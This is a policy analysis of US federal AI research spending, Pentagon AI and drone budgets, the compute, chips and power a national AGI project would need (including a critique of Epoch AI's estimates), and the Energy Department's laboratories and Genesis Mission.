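The President's budget requests are a poor guide to what agencies eventually spend, because Congress decides how much to appropriate and agencies then choose which research proposals to fund. Actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the request, which NITRD says explains part of the apparent drop. For fiscal 2025, NITRD first reported a request of $1.95 billion for core AI and now estimates spending at $2.36 billion, about 21% more. If 2026 spending exceeded the request by the same proportion, it would reach about $2.2 billion, still slightly below the 2025 estimate.

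A gap in one year is weak evidence of a pattern, and some of it may come from agencies reclassifying existing work. The Energy Department's core AI figure for 2025 almost doubled between the request and the later estimate. The 2026 figures also predate the launch of the department's Genesis Mission. The safest conclusion is that federal spending on core AI research has stayed near $2 billion a year while private spending on AI has risen enormously.

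### AI's share of all federal research

Federally funded research came to about $186 billion in 2024 dollars. Core AI research accounted for $2.24 billion, or 1.2% of this, and the wider AI total was 2.1%. NCSES puts federally funded research in 2024 at $148 billion, but in 2017 dollars. Dividing the core AI figure by that number gives 1.5%, which is too high because the AI money is in 2024 dollars.

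The shares are nearly the same when calculated from the government's own accounts. Agencies committed about $196 billion to research in fiscal 2024, making the shares 1.1% and 2.0%. In fiscal 2025 they committed just over $194 billion, according to Conor Gowder of the innovation-policy group SSTI, and core AI's share was again about 1.2%. Gowder also calculates that federal research commitments have lost 13% of their value to inflation since fiscal 2021.

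The government could increase its AI research funding several times over by moving money from other fields, if Congress allowed it. Raising core AI to 10% of federal research funding would mean taking about $17 billion a year from medicine, weapons, space and other areas. That would cause a large political fight and still fall well short of funding a crash programme, so a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need new money.

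### What the tables leave out

NITRD's published tables have no entry for classified programmes or for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, although IARPA participates in NITRD. Nobody outside government can say how much is spent on classified AI research. A secret effort to match the leading companies would be hard to conceal entirely, because it would need large numbers of chips and well-known researchers, but a few billion dollars of classified AI research could easily exist.

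NITRD also counts only research and development, so its tables generally exclude agency purchases such as access to a company's model or a drone with AI software on board. This omission matters most for the Pentagon, whose spending on AI and autonomous weapons is now many times larger than its reported AI research.

### A confusing $3.3 billion

The federal budget request for AI R&D in fiscal 2025 was $3,316 million, according to NITRD. About $676 million of that was for DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, which leaves about $2.6 billion for non-defense R&D. CSIS also gives a figure of roughly $3.3 billion, but wrongly describes it as money the government invested in "non-defense AI R&D."

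The mistake is easy to make, because NITRD's web page describes the figures as "nondefense" investments but lists military offices among the agencies. The label may be left over from the first count in 2019. AIwire (2019) reported that the original total of $973.5 million excluded the Defense Department and DARPA, whose figures were not available.

CSIS's number happens to be close to correct anyway. The May 2026 estimate of $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025 includes about $855 million of military research, which leaves about $3.3 billion for civilian research. CSIS's conclusion that civilian AI research has fallen far behind its target therefore still holds.

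In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, urged the government to double its funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commission also wanted the Defense Department to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

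The plan's target of $32 billion for civilian research in 2026 implied about $4 billion in 2023 and $16 billion in 2025. Actual civilian funding was about $2.5 billion in 2023 and $3.3 billion in 2025, even counting work in other categories that is less clearly AI. The 2026 request included about $2.2 billion, or one-fifteenth of the target. Reported military funding was $855 million in 2025, about a tenth of the $8 billion goal, although classified work would narrow that gap by an unknown amount.

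The commission's proposal is a useful test of Congress's willingness to fund AI research. The commission had a prominent chairman, proposed a specific figure and justified it on national security grounds. The figure was much lower than an AGI crash programme would probably need, yet after five years Congress hadn't come close to it. A well-argued report evidently wasn't enough to persuade Congress, though a frightening event could change this, as Sputnik did.

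### Defence money for AI and drones

The Pentagon's latest budget request includes tens of billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. Most of this money would not go to research, and much of it would not fund the kind of AI relevant to AGI.

The commonly cited figure for fiscal 2026 is the Pentagon's request for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems. *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a commercial blog about grants, gives that total without separating research from purchases. It also attributes roughly a third of the money to DARPA, a share that appears to come from dividing DARPA's entire $4.5 billion budget by $13.4 billion. DARPA's core AI request for that year was only $242 million. The $13.4 billion total is best treated as a rough indication of how much the Pentagon wanted to spend on autonomous systems of every kind, including the vehicles.

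The fiscal 2027 request is better documented. In April 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, asked for a total of $1.45 trillion. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", including $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them.

Most of the drone money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that the Pentagon established in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) found that its funding would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%. The figure appears in the Pentagon's research and development budget, so a reader might take it for the largest research programme in the country. The department's breakdown of the $53.6 billion suggests otherwise:

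- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for supply networks that can keep autonomous systems running in a war
- $4.5 billion for software and testing that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and support

Only the $4.5 billion for software and testing, about 8% of the total, is clearly development work on autonomy. Some of the other items will also involve engineering. But software that lets drones share targets is a different product from a general-purpose model, and spending more on one may not help the other much.

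The other large item is closer to what a national AGI project would need. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mostly computing. The department says it has been buying scattered clusters of chips as needs arose, and that this is inefficient and unaffordable. It wants a shared system instead, with government-owned infrastructure, some contractor-run facilities, regional computing centres, portable units for troops and a "strategic training core". Another $2.9 billion would pay for classified AI work and projects to speed up the military's use of AI.

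The $46 billion is about twenty times the government's core AI research funding, and a training core could presumably train large models. But the department's public description doesn't propose AGI, and much of the equipment would run existing models for commanders. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, describes the plan as a multi-year effort. Over five years, for example, the spending would average about $9 billion a year, far less than several technology companies each invest annually.

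Even the size of this request is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service lists what appears to be the same initiative, an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", at $29.5 billion. The difference may be because it counts only the accounts for weapons purchases and research, and leaves out items such as construction and operations.

### Money that Congress has not provided

Nearly all of the new AI and drone money depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. In an unusual move, the Pentagon asked for $350 billion of its 2027 budget as mandatory funding in that bill, including the whole $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called the approach a bet.

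By the summer of 2026, Congress had passed neither regular defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee versions included the $1 billion that the Pentagon had requested for the autonomous warfare group through the ordinary process, but nothing for the AI arsenal, because the Pentagon had requested all of that money through reconciliation. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or an emergency request.

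Congress could fund an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project without support from both parties by using reconciliation, as it did in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for national defence. Reconciliation usually requires one party to control both chambers and stay united.

Reconciliation is also poorly suited to funding continuing work. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had used the mandatory request for increases that were "kind of a one-time plus up". A one-time increase could pay for a cluster of chips, but an AGI project would also need money to run the cluster, pay its researchers and buy better chips a year or two later. For that, it would probably have to return to the regular budget, where Congress has so far provided about $2 billion a year for core AI research.

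## Could a national project buy enough chips and electricity?

A national project could probably pay for a training run hundreds of times larger than any publicly known one, and find the electricity for it. Chips are harder to get, because American companies are already buying almost everything the factories can make. For the first few years, new public money would mostly move chips from the companies to the government. The quickest way to gain computing power would be to combine the chips the leading AI companies already use, which might be worth about a year of progress.

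### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, published a detailed estimate of how large such a project could get. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a project that the government starts, which pools private computing resources and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at its peak. The paper assumes ample money and political support to focus on physical limits.

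Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year today, and matching NASA's peak share would cost about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed the higher figure for each of three years. That assumption is generous, because the figure covers all of NASA, not just Apollo, and NASA spent less in other years.

They then calculated how much computing this money would buy for a training run of 100 days:

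0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

- **0.8** is the share of the money that buys hardware. The rest covers other costs, such as buildings.
- **1 + 1.3 + 1.3²** adds up three years of purchases. Chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a dollar buys 1.69 times as much in the third year as in the first.
- **2.2 × 10¹⁰** is the number of operations per second that one dollar buys. It is for the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, working with 16-bit numbers.
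- **8,640,000** is the number of seconds in 100 days.
- **0.4** is the utilisation rate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run achieves only about 40% of their theoretical speed.
- **2** reflects a switch to less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed.

The result is proportional to the budget, so spending at the Manhattan Project's rate would buy a training run half as large. Google recently put only about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment. Using 0.65 instead of 0.8 for the first factor would lower the result to about 1 × 10²⁹, a small change for an estimate this rough.

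Berg and Ho used a second method, projecting Nvidia's sales forward to estimate how many chips the United States would have if companies simply kept buying them. Existing American hardware was worth about $99 billion, and they expected purchases to average $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would be equivalent to about 27 million H100s in computing capacity. They calculated that using all of it for 100 days would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

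This last figure looks too high. With 8-bit numbers and the same 40% utilisation, 27 million H100-equivalents would provide about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require utilisation of about 65%. The error matters little, because Berg and Ho's headline estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That was about 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of, and about 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

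In the first method, the government buys the chips, and in the second it takes control of chips that companies were going to buy anyway. The totals are similar because $244 billion a year was close to what Berg and Ho expected the whole American market to spend on AI hardware. Adding the two together would require factories to make about twice as many chips.

### How much electricity would it need?

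Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. Their power estimate appears too low by a factor of about 2.5.

Berg and Ho started with a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and added 10% for cooling and other overheads, so 27 million chips would need about 38 GW. They also assumed that newer chips do 40% more work per watt each year, which roughly halves the requirement, to about 18.5 GW. Getting from there to 7.4 GW requires multiplying by 0.4, the utilisation rate they list among their power assumptions.

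A chip that achieves 40% of its theoretical speed uses more than 40% of its maximum power, because it keeps drawing a lot of electricity while it waits for data. The site also needs enough capacity for moments when all the chips are busy.

Data from real sites also suggest a higher figure than Berg and Ho's. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, four times what Berg and Ho's total implies. Two more years of efficiency gains would bring the requirement for 27 million H100-equivalents down to about 15 GW. Epoch expects Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will use much newer chips, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and about 1.6 GW of power for computing hardware in 2028. At that rate, 27 million would need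 12 GW before cooling, and a real project would need more because most of its chips would be older and less efficient. A total of 14 to 19 GW seems realistic.

The difference between 7.4 GW and 18.5 GW matters if the project puts all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho thought that the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired power planned for 2027 could supply the whole cluster, but it would cover only about half of 18.5 GW. They also suggested expanding the power supply at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, where developers had already planned several gigawatts. For a 7.4 GW cluster, the expansion would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. For 18.5 GW, it would take about 10% or 29%. Texas might manage this with difficulty, but in Pennsylvania it would cause serious problems for the state's other electricity users.

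No existing site is close to this size. The largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1 GW of power for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The five largest planned sites would have about 9 GW between them by 2028. The power capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a single site would be big enough for all 27 million chips around 2030.

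Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the hardest case. Developers can split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that they trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A project that took over companies' chips would also take over the data centres and power supplies that already serve them. Electricity would then be a problem mainly if the project added more chips or if officials insisted on one secure site, as some proposals do.

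Companies have found ways to add power quickly. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's Stargate programme alone had about 7 GW of planned capacity by May 2026. That is nearly as much as Berg and Ho thought an entire national project would need. Many developers generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest newly proposed data centres would still run entirely off the grid.

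Local opposition may be harder to overcome. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. A project could build on military bases, although nearby residents would still object if their electricity bills rose. The federal government might also be able to claim existing power supplies, depending on its legal powers.

### Companies already spend more than Apollo

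In 2025, Berg and Ho presented $244 billion a year as an extraordinary effort. Amazon alone now expects to spend almost that much in 2026. The company figures below are the companies' own forecasts of capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compiled them from the companies' October announcements.

| Spending | Billions of dollars |
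|---|---|
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 |
| One year at NASA's peak share of GDP | 244 |
| Amazon, 2026 | 220 |
| Google, 2026 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 170 |
| Meta, 2026 | 135–145 |
| All four companies, 2026 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September. At that pace, they would spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual budget in less than eight weeks. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, which is two-thirds of that annual amount.

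Other totals differ because they include different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. Not all of this pays for AI. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

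The private build-out has also passed earlier crash programmes as a share of the economy. Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

By comparison, public spending on computing for AI researchers is tiny. For fiscal 2026, Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power.

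These comparisons understate what a government project could do if it aimed only to match a leading AI company, because most of the new data centres serve many customers and the companies that train frontier models use only part of them. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A project with $122 billion a year could outspend both companies combined.

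The project would not keep that lead for long. Epoch found that Anthropic's computing costs are growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, each company would be spending more than $122 billion a year by late 2027. This comparison slightly understates how much computing the government would get for its money, because the companies mostly rent their chips, while a project that bought its own could use them for several years. Even so, to stay ahead the project would need the kind of fast-growing budget that Congress does not usually provide.

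### Chips that money cannot quickly buy

Chip manufacturing has become the tightest limit on AI computing, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2024 and 2025, the main constraint was electricity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. By the end of 2025, it was running its most heavily used advanced production lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its newest production process through 2028.

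Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that three companies make. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix, one of the three, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Chip production is still growing despite the shortage. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Google's chip partner, Broadcom, shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025.

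Manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch has since found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to more than 40 million. Berg and Ho's 27 million is about two-thirds of that. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the United States may already have close to 27 million, a year earlier than Berg and Ho forecast.

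A government buyer would therefore find very few chips for sale, even though plenty exist. If the project spent $244 billion a year and put the share Berg and Ho assume into hardware, it would buy about $195 billion of hardware a year, nearly half of what Nvidia's data-centre business sells annually at its current rate. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of so much new demand on prices, which was reasonable in a quick estimate but is much harder to defend now. The price of renting an H100, a chip already several years old, rose about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Berg and Ho's formula assumes that each dollar buys more computing every year, but in a shortage it may buy less.

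Some supply is unavailable at any price in the short term because manufacturers have committed it under long contracts. The government might be able to have its orders filled first, but this would take chips away from Google, OpenAI or another buyer.

Berg and Ho also warn about a war over Taiwan. Nearly all AI chips depend on TSMC, and most of its facilities are in Taiwan, although it is building factories in Arizona and the first is already producing chips. A Taiwan crisis is one of the events most likely to persuade Congress to fund a national project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips. The United States would then rely mainly on the chips it already had, and controlling them would matter much more than having money to buy new ones.

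### What could public money add?

The most useful thing the government could buy is probably future manufacturing capacity. A new advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Manufacturers reasonably worry that demand will disappear before it opens, because gluts have bankrupted many memory companies. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI companies began buying far more chips.

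A government promise to buy chips for ten years, whatever happened to the AI market, would address this fear. Wartime contracts often paid for new factories, so such a promise would resemble them more closely than bidding for today's chips would. But its effects would arrive around 2029 or later, too late for anyone who expects AGI in the next two years.

Private companies are already making large guarantees of their own. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five technology companies have committed more than that sum to data centres, leases and energy. Another public guarantee would make little difference unless it were very large or covered risks that the companies refuse to take.

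Public money would matter more if private money ran out. The four largest spenders had about $62 billion of free cash flow over the past year, down 70% from the year before, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. Fortune linked a $1 trillion fall in technology stocks in October to worries about this spending. But Epoch concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. If companies did run short of money, a government could buy chips and half-finished data centres at a discount, and a national project would look far more feasible than in a boom.

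A delay also greatly changes Berg and Ho's result. They assumed three years of purchases ending in 2027, but no such programme has begun. A programme that began in January 2027 with the same $244 billion a year could afford a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, if chips kept improving at the same rate and the shortage did not raise prices.

Private companies might reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then anyway. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, they would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029, or early that year at fivefold growth. In that case, the government would have spent about $730 billion to roughly match the companies.

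This comparison is uncertain in both directions. Developers have disclosed little about the training compute of their best models since early 2025, so another model may already have used far more than Grok 4. But private growth could also slow. Epoch pointed out in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once there is little left to take, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

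The government would then have a chance to outpace the companies, but it would need to spend at that scale. An extra $1 trillion a year is about 3% of US GDP, or about eight times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

### The gain from pooling chips

Combining the leading companies' chips would avoid most of these problems. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even without new power plants. That is about a year of growth at the usual rate.

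Newer data suggest a slightly smaller gain. Epoch has estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** |

Together, the developers had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. That equals nine to eleven months of growth if computing power for frontier AI increases four- to fivefold a year. The individual estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's capacity could have been from 1 million to 2.5 million, and if it was near the top of that range, the largest developer would gain less from pooling.

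Much of this capacity also goes to serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for this in 2025 and the other half for research and training. A merged project that kept ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini running could not put all 6 million H100-equivalents into research. If it shut them down, it could roughly double its research capacity, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips and anger more than a billion users.

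The project could go further and take chips from outside the leading laboratories. The five developers were probably using less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Other chips run cloud services, smaller companies' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Taking these chips would add a lot of capacity but disrupt many businesses that have nothing to do with AGI.

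OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so merging the two companies would not give the government ownership of the hardware. The government would also need agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt software before a single project could use all the chips efficiently.

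Pooling would also give the project only a one-time increase in computing power. After the merger, its computing power would grow no faster than chip supply allowed, unless it kept taking more from everyone else. Someone who wants the United States to reach AGI a year sooner might still think this worthwhile, but a permanent advantage would have to come from more factories or better research.

Even the first year's gain would not be immediate. Berg and Ho caution that researchers need to run experiments and trial runs at increasing sizes before they risk an enormous training run, and each takes time. They suggest this may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. A project that suddenly had 3.5 times as many chips could run more of these experiments at once, but some can begin only after others have finished.

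## Could the government's own laboratories train a frontier model?

The government's laboratories probably couldn't train a model as good as the companies' current ones. If the Department of Energy receives all the machines it has announced, its laboratories will have enough chips to match the largest publicly documented training run, which dates from 2025. The leading companies have advanced since then. The department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, isn't meant to catch up with them, and companies supply many of its models.

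### What the laboratories do well

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Several descend from the Manhattan Project, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, and Argonne, which began with Fermi's reactor team.

Much of the laboratories' open research depends on the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the largest federal supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. The office funds more than 22,000 researchers at over 300 institutions, according to the *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. It also builds machines that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources, and lets outside scientists apply to use them.

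Congress gave the department $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2026, compared with $8.25 billion for its Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia rely heavily on computer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Weapons work has given the laboratories decades of experience in running enormous computers, protecting secret data and guarding sites, all of which an AGI project would need.

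They are also good at producing scientific data. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning model for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives this as an example of what the department does best. It also illustrates how the work has been split so far, with a public laboratory gathering the data and a company training the model.

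### How big are the government's supercomputers?

Supercomputers are usually ranked by how fast they calculate with 64-bit numbers. Physical simulations often need this precision because small rounding errors build up. AI training works well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster. A computer can therefore be among the world's fastest for simulation and still be small by AI companies' standards.

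The table below gives rough H100-equivalents for the department's main machines, calculated by dividing each chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers by that of an H100. The chip counts for Lux and Equinox come from Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, who calls both machines "modest". The figure for Solstice comes from Nvidia's October 2025 announcement.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
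|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 15,000 | In use since 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 64,000 Intel Max | Up to 54,000 | In use |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | In use, mainly for nuclear weapons |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 10,000 AMD MI355X | 25,000 | Announced for 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia B200 | 23,000 | Announced for 2026 |
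| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000 | Announced, no firm date |

The first five come to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Solstice would raise the total to about 390,000, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's. The department has ordered other machines, including Discovery for Oak Ridge, Doudna for Lawrence Berkeley, and Mission and Vision for Los Alamos. But OpenAI and its competitors have also kept buying.

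Single sites are a fairer comparison for a single training run. Anthropic's 1 GW site in Indiana, the largest in November 2026, would support roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as OpenAI's were at the end of 2025. That is about four times as many as Solstice would have.

Solstice would still be a serious machine. If the department used all of it for 100 days, with 16-bit numbers and the 40% utilisation that Berg and Ho assumed, it could manage:

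230,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The second term is the number of operations an H100 can perform each second. The result is more than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Using 8-bit numbers could double the result.

But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest runs should now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three to six times what Solstice could do. By this measure, the government would be about a year behind when it switched the machine on. It would then fall further behind, because companies add chips continuously while the department tends to buy a big machine and keep it for five years or more.

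Even this assumes that the department would give one project the whole machine. Its open supercomputers normally divide their time among many research teams, and El Capitan is used for weapons work. Private partners are also entitled to use some of the new machines. Under the arrangement announced for Lux, the department hosts the computer, companies supply the equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing power. The project would also need spare chips for trial runs and researchers who have trained frontier models before, most of whom work for the companies.

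### Has any public body come close?

No public body is known to have trained a frontier model. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, probably came closest with Falcon 180B, which it released in September 2023. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text. Falcon had 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The institute trained Falcon on chips rented from Amazon.

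Projects on public supercomputers have been further behind. In 2022 an international group of researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face trained a model called BLOOM on a French government supercomputer. It used about as much compute as GPT-3 but came out two years later. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around one-eightieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in the same year.

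Compute isn't the same as quality, and the Swiss team had other aims, such as publishing its data and covering many languages. A government could also have a secret model. These examples still suggest that public bodies can train large models competently when they decide to, but they have never spent enough to find out whether they could do it at the frontier.

### What is the Genesis Mission?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the secretary of energy in charge of carrying out the mission and gives the President's science adviser general leadership across agencies.

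The order's stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI for scientific discovery, and it never mentions AGI. The mission's best-known goal, doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, comes from the launch announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and isn't in the order. Research productivity is hard to measure, so it may be difficult to tell in 2035 whether the mission has succeeded.

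At the centre of the plan is a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to connect four things:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure commercial cloud services
- government scientific data, including some that is secret or belongs to companies
- AI models for particular sciences, along with AI agents that can plan and run parts of a research project
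- robotic laboratories that can carry out the experiments an AI system proposes

A chemist, for example, might use a model trained on the government's data to suggest a new material, simulate it on a supercomputer, and have a robotic laboratory make and test it. The results would then go back into the data. Trump gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version of this system on at least one scientific problem, if it had the money.

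The department chose 26 problems, including fusion energy, nuclear clean-up, the electricity grid and particle accelerator design. IFP contrasts this list with the Manhattan Project's single goal and urges the department to pick fewer problems. It also notes that most of the 26 grew out of research already under way at the laboratories, which is a sensible way to start quickly.

More than 5,000 teams applied for the first large round of grants. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Axios this was a departmental record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest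 project will spend $60 million over three years on making nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run. Many of the others are much smaller, and Lockwood describes the first type of grant as less than $1 million for six to nine months.

In October the department added 12 larger projects, worth $159 million in total, and six small ones. The department puts the first-year total at 297, although the announced awards add up to 296. The new projects include a detailed computer model of a fusion device and a much bigger database of RNA structures.

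The work described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is the same kind of applied science as before, but the announcement repeatedly uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier releases used "AI". A reader could easily mistake this change in wording for the start of a government AGI project.

### Is there any new money?

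About 15 federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

The $5 billion pledged is more than twice what the whole government spent on core AI research in 2025, so probably little of it is new money. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the agencies' contributions include existing kinds of support, such as datasets and facilities, as well as funding and awards. On the day of the pledge, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

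Critics say the department has paid for Genesis by relabelling or diverting other research money. Lockwood found that some of the programmes funded by the first $320 million in awards, from December 2025, were older than Genesis. He understands that the department took the $293 million for the next round from its research offices, called it Genesis funding and made their scientists compete to get it back.

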